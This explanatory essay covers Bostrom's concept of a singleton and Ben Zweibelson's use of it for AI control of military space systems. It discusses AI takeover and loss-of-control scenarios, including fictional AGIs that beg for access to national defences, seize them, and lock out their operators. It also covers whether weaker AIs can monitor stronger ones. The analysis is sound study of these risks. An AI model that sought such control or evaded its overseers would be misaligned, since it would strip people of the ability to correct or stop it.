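# The singleton: one superintelligent AI in control of military and space security systems

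## What is a singleton?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the late 1990s, taking it from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. A world government with real power over every country would be a singleton, as would an AI too capable for any government, company or rival machine to stop.

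Military writers have since applied the idea to space, because a machine that commanded the satellites, sensors and weapons that states depend on would have much of what is needed to rule the world. A singleton is easily confused with two other situations. An AI might run one state's space defences, or a state might use AI to dominate the others. Other independent powers could still exist in both cases, whereas a true singleton would have no independent power beside or above it.

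### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives a singleton's top agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The agency must be able to stop every threat, whether external, such as an invading army or a rival AI, or internal, such as a coup, a secession or a revolution. A dictator who would probably, but not certainly, survive a rebellion does not qualify. The agency must also protect its supremacy, so a state that nobody could conquer does not qualify if it could not stop another state from becoming its equal.

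A singleton must also have the power to control its domain. This excludes an agency in a bunker that nobody could damage but that had no influence on anything outside. Such an agency could not raise taxes or decide who holds which land, which are among the most basic things that states do. Both powers in the definition are abilities, so a singleton could have them while hardly ever using them.

Bostrom took several years to reach this wording. *Re: List of Zone Barriers* (Bostrom, 1998), a message to an internet mailing list, defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and whose behaviour is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. Two months later, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) told the same list that he was still looking for a really good definition. The idea first appeared in print in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom,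 2002), which described a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. The 2005 version is stricter than the 1998 one in at least one respect, because it requires a singleton to be able to stop anyone who tries to compete with it, whereas a power could meet the 1998 definition merely because nobody had tried.

### The forms it could take

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine could also be a singleton, provided that nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Another example is a "transcending upload", a human mind that is transferred to a computer, enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then takes over the world. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) adds a stable alliance of leading powers.

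Two other examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts the shared values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. He had already discussed a similar idea, which he called the strong convergence hypothesis, in his 1997–98 essay *Predictions from Philosophy?*. Every advanced civilisation might build superintelligent machines that all find the same sound reason against colonising space indiscriminately, which would explain why nobody has seen signs of alien colonisation.

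The other example is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. While few people follow it, an outsider loses little by staying out. Once enough people have adopted it and can reliably check who complies, staying out becomes a serious disadvantage, which gives the remaining outsiders a self-interested reason to join. A universally adopted code would create a singleton only if it were also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

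These two examples fit the phrase "decision-making agency" only loosely. The moral code at least includes a way to deal with people who defect. Shared values don't, so a world that had merely converged on them would meet the definition only if the convergence were reliable enough that no serious dissenter could appear later. Pablo, who created the entry on singletons for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, offers a looser test that covers both examples, under which humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. For Bostrom, everything on the list shares the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but all of them end up worse off.

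The range of examples also shows that the definition leaves a singleton's character largely open. A singleton has no outside competitors, but it could contain an enormous variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policy. In his September 1998 message, Bostrom went further and allowed that a singleton could choose to have a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside it.

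A singleton does not have to be visible. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that people would almost never notice in daily life. He also warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement.

A singleton does not have to be artificial or superintelligent. A world republic run by ordinary people would qualify if it could defeat every challenge to its position. The definition leaves open whether ordinary people could do that without much better surveillance and enforcement than exist today.

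A singleton does not have to be benevolent either. *Singleton*, an entry on the LessWrong forum's wiki by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, points out that a singleton might obliterate civilisation upon coming to power. It would then be a world order with nobody left to govern, which the two powers do not rule out.

### How far its power must reach

A government of the entire Earth might still not be a singleton. Bostrom says that it would not count if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach of the planet. A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy. An independent colony on Mars with its own industry and rockets could become a rival, and a government that could not prevent this would not be supreme. A colony that the government effectively controlled would not pose this problem. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton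 without any change on Earth if a distant settlement became able to refuse its orders.

At the other extreme, Bostrom's definition allows many singletons at once if they are out of causal contact, meaning they are so far apart that nothing that happens in one can ever affect another. Some regions are permanently separated in this way because the universe is expanding and no influence travels faster than light.

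There is a gap between these two statements. Consider two civilisations that can exchange radio signals but could not send a weapon to each other in less than ten thousand years. They are in causal contact, but it is unclear whether either is "within reach" of the other, and Bostrom does not settle the matter. If any causal contact disqualified a singleton, nobody could be sure that one existed without first ruling out unknown civilisations elsewhere. According to the LessWrong essay *What can we say about the cosmic host*, Bostrom argued in 2024 that superintelligent civilisations may already exist in a large or infinite universe. A more usable reading is that "within reach" covers any power able to threaten the singleton or obstruct its control. On that reading, the required domain grows as weapons and spacecraft improve. For now it covers the Earth and the space around it, because no independent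 power is known to exist anywhere else.

### What it is not

People most often confuse a singleton with a world government. *Singleton*, a forum post subtitled "the risks and benefits of one world governments", treats the two as the same thing. In Bostrom's usage, a world government is one of many types of singleton, but a weak one whose member states could leave at will would not qualify, because it could not prevent threats to its position.

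An exchange from November 1998 shows how much a singleton can differ from a world government. Bostrom had suggested that a singleton might adopt the goal of letting humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion. Peter McCluskey, another member of the mailing list, replied that the right name for this was a "noncoercive world government", and that the phrase sounded odd for good reason. Bostrom answered with the example of people who live as uploads inside computers. The singleton could arrange their environment so that violence and theft were physically impossible. It would then need no police or punishments, and could leave people alone within the conditions it had set. McCluskey's label still partly fits, since whoever sets those conditions holds more power than any government in history.

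A hegemon is a state that leads the others. It is stronger than any of them and can often get its way, but they keep their own armies, tax their own citizens, and sometimes refuse its demands. A very strong hegemon may come close to being a singleton, but it is not one while another power can still successfully defy it on matters of survival or supremacy.

The technological singularity is a claim about intelligence and progress. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In a response that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, Vinge later reduced the idea to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress harder to understand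 than those of the past (Hanson, 1998, *Singularity: Vinge responds*). He added that this leaves the shape of the world afterwards entirely unspecified. A singleton is one shape it could take. Bostrom also distinguished the singularity from what follows it, writing in 1998 that several paths might lead on from a singularity and that human choices beforehand might determine which one came about.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Both terms describe ability and imply nothing about political position. Ten superintelligent systems could hold one another in check, in which case none of them would be a singleton.

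An agent has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to achieve complete world domination. Such an agent could form a singleton, but it might decline to use its lead, or lose it first. The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers remain at the top level. Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define a multipolar world more narrowly, as an outcome in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

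Writers on AI use its opposite, "unipolar", for more than singletons. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, another forum post, applies it both to an AGI that escapes control and becomes a singleton and to a future in which AI companies work closely with their government or come under its ownership. The second future concentrates AI within one country but, at least at first, does not change the position of any other country.

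### Four test cases

The United States in 1995 came about as close to being a singleton as any modern state has. The Soviet Union had collapsed four years earlier, and no other country had comparable armed forces or a comparable presence in space. But the United States was only a hegemon, because it lacked both of the powers that define a singleton. Russia had inherited thousands of nuclear warheads, and the United States could not have prevented a Russian attack that would have destroyed it. In 2002, Bostrom still listed the American and Russian arsenals among the threats to humanity, and he described the world of that time as one with "lots of autonomous powers". The United States also lacked control of the domain. It could not tax the French, redraw China's borders, or stop either country from testing nuclear weapons, which both did in 1995 over American objections.

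The United Nations Security Council is a single body, and the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out its decisions on peace and security. But each of its five permanent members can veto any substantive decision, so the top level of the system contains at least five independent agencies rather than one. The Council also has no army or power to tax, and it cannot stop a permanent member from ignoring it or going to war. Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations "limited forms of world government", which seems right.

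The Council fails less because it has several members than because those members are free to disagree. If the five permanently bound themselves to act together, and could enforce the agreement on one another and on everyone else, they would be the stable alliance of leading powers on Bostrom's list. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal from 1946, would have moved slightly in that direction by placing atomic energy under an international authority and preventing the veto from protecting violators. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

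An AI that runs one state's defences is not a singleton, even if it is superintelligent and decides within seconds which satellites to move and which missiles to intercept. Its government has authority over it, and other states are outside its control. Controlling every weapon the country owns would not make it a singleton while foreign governments kept forces that it could not defeat.

Suppose the state then used the AI to disarm all its rivals permanently. The state would be the singleton as long as its leaders could still overrule or replace the AI. If they could not, the AI itself would be the singleton. These two cases might look identical from the outside, with the same satellites in orbit and the same officials making announcements. The difference is who would prevail if the leaders and the AI disagreed, which might not happen for years. It is therefore important to distinguish an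 AI that serves a dominant state from an AI that has become the singleton, even though one could turn into the other without any visible event.

An AI that only enforces a ban on war is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Such an AI might disable any army that attacks another and leave states to run their own schools, courts and budgets. It could count as a singleton despite this limited role, because Bostrom says a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that operates without much disturbance to people's lives.

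To have the power to prevent threats, the AI would need to do more than defeat armies. States might try to get rid of it without fighting a war, for instance by secretly building a stronger AI or cutting off its electricity. If it could stop all such attempts, it would meet this condition, but it would be enforcing much more than a ban on war. Otherwise, it would be a powerful peacekeeper whose position depended on the tolerance of others.

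It is less clear whether the AI meets the condition of control over its domain. It decides one large question about territory by preventing anyone from moving borders by force, but it collects no taxes. Bostrom's condition concerns what the agency is able to do, so an AI that could control taxation and other major matters but chose not to would meet it. An AI that could only stop wars would probably not, because it could do nothing about most other global coordination problems, and Bostrom treats the ability to solve those as the property that all singletons share. Two AIs could therefore behave identically, and only the one with larger unused powers would be a singleton.

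### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it is "more likely true than not". He bases this mainly on the long historical trend towards larger political units and the prospect of technologies that could help one agency gain or keep control.

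Bostrom's singleton hypothesis sets no date, and the singleton could be good or bad, human or artificial. A world republic formed peacefully in three thousand years would confirm the hypothesis, as would an AI takeover this decade. Extinction before any singleton formed would make it false. Bostrom's belief in the hypothesis is therefore not a forecast that an AI will seize power, let alone that it would do so through weapons in space.

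Bostrom's position has shifted. In 1998 he discussed a bolder "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". By 2002 he wrote only that the question was open. In the 2005 version he again leaned towards thinking a singleton would form, but he dropped the near date and said only that it might, once formed, be perpetually stable. Later summaries often include permanence in the definition, which makes the hypothesis harder to satisfy than the one Bostrom endorsed.

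Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that power is more likely to be stably distributed among many competing and cooperating AI systems than held by a single dominant one, although theoretical debate has focused mostly on singletons. This conflicts with Bostrom's hypothesis less than it seems to, because the hypothesis has no deadline. A long multipolar period after AGI arrives would be evidence against a sudden takeover by one machine, but a singleton could still form much later.

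## How did military writers come to apply the idea to space?

In *Reconceptualizing the Space Domain Beyond Historic Perspectives of Warfare*, Ben Zweibelson (2023) suggested that a superintelligent AI might one day run military space systems and protect people throughout the solar system. Zweibelson is a retired US Army infantry officer who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, which is responsible for American military operations in space, but he writes in a personal capacity. He took the word "singleton" from Bostrom and discussed it at greater length in two articles that year. By February 2026, he expected such a machine roughly half a century sooner than he had before.

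The singleton takes up only a few sentences of the 2023 space paper. Zweibelson spends most of it arguing against the habit of treating space as an extension of the sea or the air. Unlike a sunken ship, a destroyed satellite stays on the battlefield, because its wreckage remains in orbit and may hit the attacker's own spacecraft. He wants officers to take seriously some possibilities that sound absurd, and reminds them that nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, the *New York Times* predicted that aeroplanes were ten million years away.

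### From fragile crews to a machine protector

Zweibelson starts from the fact that keeping people alive in space is expensive, because a spacecraft has to imitate the gravity and protection that Earth supplies. Machines need far less, and they already do the military work in orbit, either automatically or under the control of operators on the ground. Zweibelson can imagine 50,000 people living on Mars in a century, but he expects anyone who goes there in the next few decades to be a visitor who spends most of each day surviving. A country that put a nuclear weapon in orbit would therefore not send a crew to look after it. The weapon would operate under some kind of AI control, and its designers would choose whether the machine or somebody on the ground made the final decision.

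Distance makes it harder for people on the ground to control weapons in space. In 1958 Lieutenant General Donald Putt of the US Air Force proposed a missile base on the Moon for use against the Soviet Union. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, answered that a warhead would take five days to reach Earth, by which time the war might be over. Orders can also arrive too late. The Battle of New Orleans took place in 1815, more than two weeks after the American and British governments signed a peace treaty, and an armed spacecraft orbiting Mars might likewise attack before it received word of a settlement.

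Commanders have long dealt with poor communications by delegating. Submarine crews carry orders for when they cannot reach their commanders, and by the time of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leaders had allowed officers on the island to launch short-range nuclear weapons on their own judgement. Zweibelson expects governments to delegate to machines in space in the same way. Competition would push them to delegate more, because a country with autonomous weapons could act before an opponent whose weapons need human approval.

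The singleton is the extreme case of this idea. He reasons that an AI that became a thousand times more intelligent than the smartest person might coordinate spacecraft better than any group of people could. A singleton "granted control of some, or all military space security systems" could protect societies whose settlements and trade stretched across the solar system. He thinks it might also take on responsibility for all of humanity. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that human space forces already have such a duty, so a country able to deflect an asteroid heading for North Korea would have to do so even if the two countries were at war.

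The early steps are persuasive, except for Zweibelson's suggestion that satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, may already be too far away for a person to approve or interrupt what they do. A radio signal covers that distance in about an eighth of a second, far less time than a person needs to think. Near Earth, the speed of combat limits human control much more than distance does.

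The last step of his argument is far weaker. Signal delays are a reason to let separate spacecraft make their own decisions, but not to put a single AI in charge of all of them. He writes himself that only decentralised command will work far from Earth. An AI in Colorado would have to wait as long for news from Mars as a general in Colorado.

The word "granted" is also a problem. If a government grants an AI control and can take that control back, the AI is subordinate to the government and is not a singleton. An AI that controls only some of the military systems in space is not a singleton either, because somebody else controls the rest.

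Bostrom's 2005 essay mentions independent colonies as an obstacle to a singleton, although a note in one of the companion articles says he did not explore a future in which colonies on other planets develop their own governments. Zweibelson instead treats distant settlements as something a singleton could protect.

### Where the human stands

Military writers describe the use of weapons as a loop of deciding, acting and learning from the result. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) traces how people might move from the centre of that loop to underneath it. The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to a computer like very slow wheezing, like a whale's.

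| Position | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve each significant action | An operator decides when a drone fires |
| On the loop | Watch, and interrupt if necessary | A defence system shoots down rockets by itself but asks before it fires at an aircraft |
| Behind (or off) the loop | Find out afterwards what the machine did | A distant spacecraft fights without waiting for orders |
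| Under the loop | Live with decisions that they cannot change and may not understand | A singleton governs all of civilisation |

He uses "under the loop" in two senses. In the space paper, it describes people who cannot readily understand what an AI is doing. In *Whale Songs*, it describes all of humanity as the ward of a singleton that makes every essential decision. Either situation can occur without the other. Engineers who have no idea how a system reached its answer may still be able to switch it off, and people who have that control are not living under a singleton. The subjects of a tyrant may be unable to remove him even though they understand him.

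Zweibelson expects much of the movement down the table to happen by consent. Armed forces that get better results from AI will want more of it, and their opponents will feel compelled to keep up. The officer who supervises the system will gradually stop understanding it and become what Zweibelson calls "willing" but "unwitting". The officer would still sit at the same console and approve the same requests, so an outside observer might notice no change. This plausibly explains how an AI could come to run one country's defences without a coup, but not how it would then acquire every other country's.

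### The singleton paradox

Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, asks what a singleton would do to war and says little about space. A singleton might end war for everybody, or it might set off a catastrophic war between those who had one and those trying to build one. He thinks nobody can tell in advance, because what happens after a superintelligence takes charge lies beyond an "event horizon", the term for the boundary of a black hole, from which no information returns.

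This is a paradox only in a loose sense, since two opposite outcomes can both be possible without contradiction. It is closer to a trap, in which a government builds the machine to protect itself from its rivals and ends up with something that may choose its own goals and that the government cannot overrule.

He expects governments to walk into the trap because each will fear that another is about to build a singleton first. He compares their situation with the races to build nuclear weapons and quantum computers, but thinks the winner of this race would hand control to the machine. People kept control of nuclear weapons, and deterrence worked in part because the leaders on both sides shared a human outlook on life and death. He imagines the United States, Israel and China all coming close to building a singleton at the same time. The first AI completed might persuade the other countries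 to give up their own projects in return for its protection, or it might attack them. A country that saw itself losing might strike before the winner was ready.

Zweibelson gives two reasons why the makers would lose control. The first is that anything people design contains their mistakes and assumptions, which a cleverer machine could exploit. The second is that a lesser intelligence cannot build a prison for a greater one. The point about mistakes is sound, but the claim about prisons does not follow from the meaning of "superintelligence". A bank vault can hold someone much cleverer than the locksmith, because escape depends on what the prisoner can reach as well as on intelligence. This objection offers little comfort in the military case, though, because the makers have already given the AI command of satellites and missiles.

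The outcome depends on whom the singleton favours. A benevolent singleton could bring peace and prosperity to everyone, which would make war obsolete. A partisan one would put one population first, presumably that of the country that built it. A hostile one could enslave or exterminate humanity.

He also imagines stranger variants, in which the singleton breeds people as foot soldiers to conquer other worlds or keeps them in a zoo whose bars they cannot perceive. He points out that ants in a museum cannot know that they are not in the wild. People in the zoo might likewise sincerely believe that they lived under a benevolent ruler, which would make the outcomes hard to tell apart from the inside.

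In the partisan case, if an American AI defeated every rival but American leaders could still overrule it, the singleton would be the United States rather than the AI. Zweibelson does not separate this case from one in which nobody could overrule the AI, although the difference determines whether the country would gain anything by winning the race.

Governments could instead form an alliance to stop anyone from building a singleton, by banning the research or setting up an international body to police it. He calls this the "most far-fetched" scenario. He argues that humanity has never managed to prevent a technology of this kind, and that software gives off no radiation for inspectors to detect.

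The historical argument is overstated. States have failed to abolish nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, some eighty years after the first explosion. On detection, Zweibelson partly changed his mind in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He now thinks the data centres, advanced chips and specialist staff needed for AGI may be conspicuous enough to make international enforcement possible. He still doubts that authoritarian governments would accept real restrictions, which is a serious obstacle, but one of political will rather than detection.

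### Skynet and the Borg

Most people's idea of an all-powerful machine comes from films and television. Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war and hunts down the survivors. The Borg, in *Star Trek*, are a collective of part-machine beings who absorb other species. Zweibelson says that neither is a singleton, because human heroes keep outwitting them. Skynet has better technology than its opponents but makes the same sort of errors, and the Borg have a vast number of bodies but share a mind only about as cunning as a human's. He argues that a real superintelligence would have no such weaknesses, and that nobody could explain its reasons using the familiar logic of human strategy.

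He is right that Skynet and the Borg are not singletons, but his reason is wrong. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to defeat every threat to its supremacy, but it doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. Skynet falls short because an armed resistance survives and threatens it. The Borg fall short because they share the galaxy with other powers they have failed to subdue. If Skynet had permanently crushed the resistance and controlled whatever was left, it could have become a singleton without becoming more intelligent.

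Zweibelson acknowledges in the same article that Bostrom's concept is broader than AI. In a note, he allows that a network of people could form a singleton if they designed it to act as one. But he soon goes back to treating superintelligence as the essential feature. In another note, he concedes that a superintelligent singleton might do exactly what an ordinary hostile AI would do, in which case people could not tell them apart. The distinction could even harm military planning, because a planner watching for an AI beyond human understanding might overlook a less capable one that controls many missiles.

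His reading of history has the same fault. He thinks the main reason no dictator or empire has ever become a singleton is that people are not intelligent enough to govern everyone well. A simpler explanation is that every empire had rivals it could not defeat and territory it could not hold. A ruler of ordinary intelligence with vastly better weapons and surveillance than anyone else might have succeeded.

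### Two national AIs at war

The 2026 article opens with a story set in the near future. OpenAI announces an early form of AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027 after stealing and copying American work. The US government takes over the leading American systems, and both countries enjoy several years of remarkable scientific progress. The American AGI then begs for full access to the country's defences, arguing that nothing else can stop its Chinese counterpart. It takes total control of them on 27 May 2030. Within twelve hours, the Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and responds. The two systems invisibly destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, leaving humanity in seventeenth-century conditions and unsure which side won.

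Zweibelson calls this a "phantasmal war", a conflict that people may be unable to perceive or understand. In another form, an AI would attack a society's shared sense of what is real, so that its citizens would no longer know whether they were fighting or had already lost.

The story's race to build a singleton ends without one. Neither AI qualifies, because each runs one state's defences and cannot prevent the other from destroying it. Elsewhere in the article, Zweibelson writes of wars between "adversarial singleton entities", which is a contradiction under Bostrom's definition.

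The article closes with a second story, also set in 2030. China uses its AGI against Taiwan, and almost overnight 80 per cent of Taiwanese citizens lose the will to resist. Most of the rest make little use of certain social media or computers. Russia, which has fallen behind, explodes four nuclear weapons in low orbit. Within two days the blasts and their radiation have destroyed every satellite in low and medium orbits, and debris makes further launches impossible. In October the United States and its NATO allies switch on an AGI defence system that operates through a worldwide fleet of high-altitude balloons. The leaders of 27 countries promise that people will make all the major decisions, but one week later the system locks out its operators.

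This ending is hard to reconcile with the argument of the space paper. The AI that escapes control has no working satellites in the lower orbits and cannot launch new ones, so it takes over using balloons and weapons nearer the ground. If an AI can do that, it does not need command of space to become a singleton. The story also ends too early to show whether a singleton has emerged. The AI has escaped its makers by locking out its American and allied operators, but it may still face Chinese and Russian forces that it cannot defeat.

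A race between national projects also need not end with one machine in control. Zweibelson cites a 2025 Rand Corporation study that includes a "wild frontier" scenario, in which AGI spreads through open or pirated software and many actors adapt it to their own purposes. He thinks this would lead to failed states and pre-emptive attacks. He may be right, but this would be a dangerous multipolar world rather than a singleton.

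### From the end of the century to 2030

In three years, Zweibelson moved his earliest date for a singleton from about 2075 to about 2028. In *The Singleton Paradox*, he gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100, and wrote in a section heading that "our robot overlords are still some ways off". He tentatively suggested that a singleton or radically enhanced humans might rule by 2075–2100, but allowed that it might take centuries. In 2026 he called 2027–30 the crucial window for AGI and thought a singleton might follow AGI in less than a year. He still accepts that his AGI estimates could be wrong by a decade or two.

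Some of this shift reflects progress in AI. He mentions that xAI's Grok 4 scored 44.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of several thousand extremely hard questions from many disciplines. But he also changed his sources. The 2023 dates came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and its survey of experts, which Vincent Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012–13, so the dates were about ten years old when he used them. For the 2026 dates he relied heavily on *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicts very rapid progress once AI can do AI research.

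The newer dates fit the recent pace of AI much better, at least for AGI. They are less convincing for a singleton, partly because Zweibelson treats "AGI" and "superintelligence" as synonyms at the start of the article, which turns a forecast of AI that matches people into a forecast of AI that greatly surpasses them. Even a superintelligence would not be a singleton until it had overcome every other power, and forecasts of its intelligence do not cover how long that would take.

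A deeper problem is that his forecasts of what the machine would do are hard to reconcile with his own views on prediction. He says a superintelligence would be unfathomable to the best human strategists, and he ends the space paper by denying that anyone can predict the future of complex systems. Yet he predicts that a superintelligence would escape its makers, and that an AGI from a laboratory in Berkeley would eliminate a rival about to emerge in Beijing "at all costs".

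These claims can be partly reconciled. A spectator can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting any of the moves. But the spectator knows that the champion wants to win, whereas Zweibelson insists that nobody will know what the AI wants. He could reply that almost any goal is easier to achieve without a rival. That is a good reason to expect hostility, but not to expect it however risky it is. War is risky for machines too, as both AGIs discover in his opening story, and a very intelligent machine might prefer to make a deal.

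His advice contains the same tension. He wants what he calls the "Free World" to reach AGI first and to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Following Aschenbrenner, he thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make the technology safer, perhaps by using weaker but more trustworthy AIs to watch the strongest one. But if no lesser intelligence can contain a greater one, as he argued in 2023, the weaker AIs will fail and the winner of the race will be the first to lose control. His advice makes sense only if controlling a superintelligence is difficult but possible. In that case, his 2023 claim was too strong, and a state might win the race and keep control of the AI.

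## What would it mean for an AI to control space security systems?

Space security systems are the satellites, sensors, ground stations, launchers and weapons that people use to monitor space, operate in it, defend it or keep others out of it. An AI that controlled all of them could follow most large military movements on Earth, cut armed forces off from their navigation and communications, and decide who reached orbit. It would not directly control factories, power stations or soldiers. No AI has anything close to this level of control today. Software makes many routine decisions in orbit, but governments and companies set its limits and can change them.

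### What each system gives its controller

All other space security work depends on knowing where objects are. Radars and telescopes track about 33,500 objects in orbit, of which roughly 15,700 were working satellites in the spring of 2026. Whoever has the best catalogue of them can warn satellite operators of collisions, notice when a rival's satellite changes course, and work out who was responsible when a satellite fails. Intentions are harder to establish than positions. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Empower Intelligence Analysis in the Space Domain*, by Marquay Edmondson, a US Space Force officer writing in a personal capacity, calls establishing them one of the most demanding tasks in intelligence. For example, analysts have to distinguish China's commercial activity in orbit from its military activity. Edmondson wants AI to help analysts, but an AI that made such judgements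 by itself would strongly influence what its country regarded as an attack.

Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, which gives leaders up to half an hour before an intercontinental missile arrives. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm; sunlight on clouds had triggered the sensors. The controller of a warning system has great power over the people who must decide whether to fire back, even without power over the missiles themselves, because those people have very little time to check its warnings.

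Reconnaissance satellites photograph the ground, map it by radar through cloud and darkness, and locate radio transmitters. Each pixel in the sharpest commercial images covers about 30 centimetres, so the images are sharp enough to count tanks but not to recognise a face. A fleet of 500 such satellites could pass over most places about every six hours. In Via Satellite's *Space Defense in 2040* (2026), a collection of expert forecasts, Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expects satellites to watch almost every spot on Earth around the clock by 2040. The controller of such a fleet could find an army preparing to attack and choose whether to warn the victim.

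Navigation satellites broadcast time signals from which a receiver works out its position. Armed forces use these signals to guide weapons, and phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges use them to keep time. Whoever controls the satellites can give their own side a better service than others get, as the US government did until 2000 by making the civilian GPS signal less accurate. But Russia, China and the European Union have their own systems, so a country that lost access to one could often turn to another.

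Satellites carry less than 5 per cent of the world's communications, and cables carry most of the rest. But ships, aircraft, drones and soldiers in remote places often have no alternative to satellites. An AI that controlled the satellites could therefore isolate a distant fleet much more easily than a city.

Weapons against satellites threaten all of these services. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, announced that the United States also had "space control weapons" in orbit. Smith (2026) reports in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* that no public official had said this before and that Meink refused to give details. The Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* suggests that they are probably jammers or similar devices,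 because debris from a destroyed satellite would endanger American spacecraft too. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional weapons. An AI with enough of these weapons could deprive a rival's forces of their satellites without killing anyone.

A shield of orbiting interceptors that reliably stopped every missile would let its owner attack nuclear-armed states without fear of retaliation. Each interceptor would aim to hit a missile during the few minutes when the missile's engines are burning, and could do so only if its own orbit happened to bring it within range. The number of interceptors required is a serious obstacle. Swope points out that an interceptor satellite's missile could also strike a target on the ground. John Shaw, a former deputy commander of US Space Command, doubts that such satellites will be part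 of a future missile defence. He told Via Satellite that space's decisive contribution would be detecting and tracking missiles.

Rockets that carry satellites are not usually weapons, but control over launches matters because satellites wear out and enemies can destroy them. An AI that could launch replacements and stop others from doing so might outlast a rival that started with better satellites. It would also decide who had access to resources beyond Earth.

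Asteroid deflection is the least developed of these systems. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft steered itself for about four hours and crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, shortening Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. An asteroid would be a poor weapon, since an attacker would need a suitable one and probably years of preparation visible to other countries' telescopes. An AI that controlled deflection would more realistically have power over how to carry out a genuine rescue. Pushing an asteroid gradually moves the expected point of impact across the Earth's surface, so a deflection that stopped halfway could save one country by endangering another.

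### Advice, delegation and final authority

"Control" can mean several things. Suppose a Chinese satellite drifts towards an American one. An AI that only advises might report that the Chinese satellite is probably taking photographs and recommend moving the American one away, and an officer would decide. An AI with delegated authority might move the American satellite without asking, and jam the Chinese one if it came closer than the AI's orders allowed. An AI with final authority would set the permitted distance itself, and would keep jamming even if the general in charge told it to stop.

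Only an AI with final authority could be a singleton, because the other two have a superior. It would also have to prevail over every other country's forces. Whether authority is delegated or final depends mostly on whether people can still change the system's rules, not on how fast it acts or how many of its decisions a person sees. In Israel, a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds with no human involved. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) explains that this works because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. People are, in Zweibelson's terms, off the loop for each warning, but they still control the system because they can rewrite its rules.

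Formal authority over an AI can also give people little real control. If switching off a missile-defence AI for an hour would leave a country defenceless during a crisis, its leaders might have the legal right and the technical means to do it, yet never dare. An AI adviser could be similarly hard to overrule if officers had no other way to make sense of the data. In practice, people control an AI only if they would be willing to accept the consequences of overruling it, and that might change from one day to the next.

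### What software decides today

Much of what satellites do by themselves does not involve AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025) separates three ideas that people often confuse. Automation carries out a programmed action when something triggers it. Autonomy lets a machine operate without human control in less predictable surroundings. AI makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, often after learning from data, and may do so only to help a person. Large satellite fleets, for instance, increasingly avoid collisions autonomously, but they use conventional algorithms because there have been too few real collisions to train an AI on.

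| System | What software can do without approval | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Match sightings to known objects and predict close approaches | Whether a manoeuvre is hostile |
| Missile warning | Detect the heat of a launch | Whether it is an attack, and how to respond |
| Reconnaissance | Sort images and, on some satellites, choose which data to send down first | Which targets to strike |
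| Communications | Move satellites out of the way of other objects | Who receives the service |
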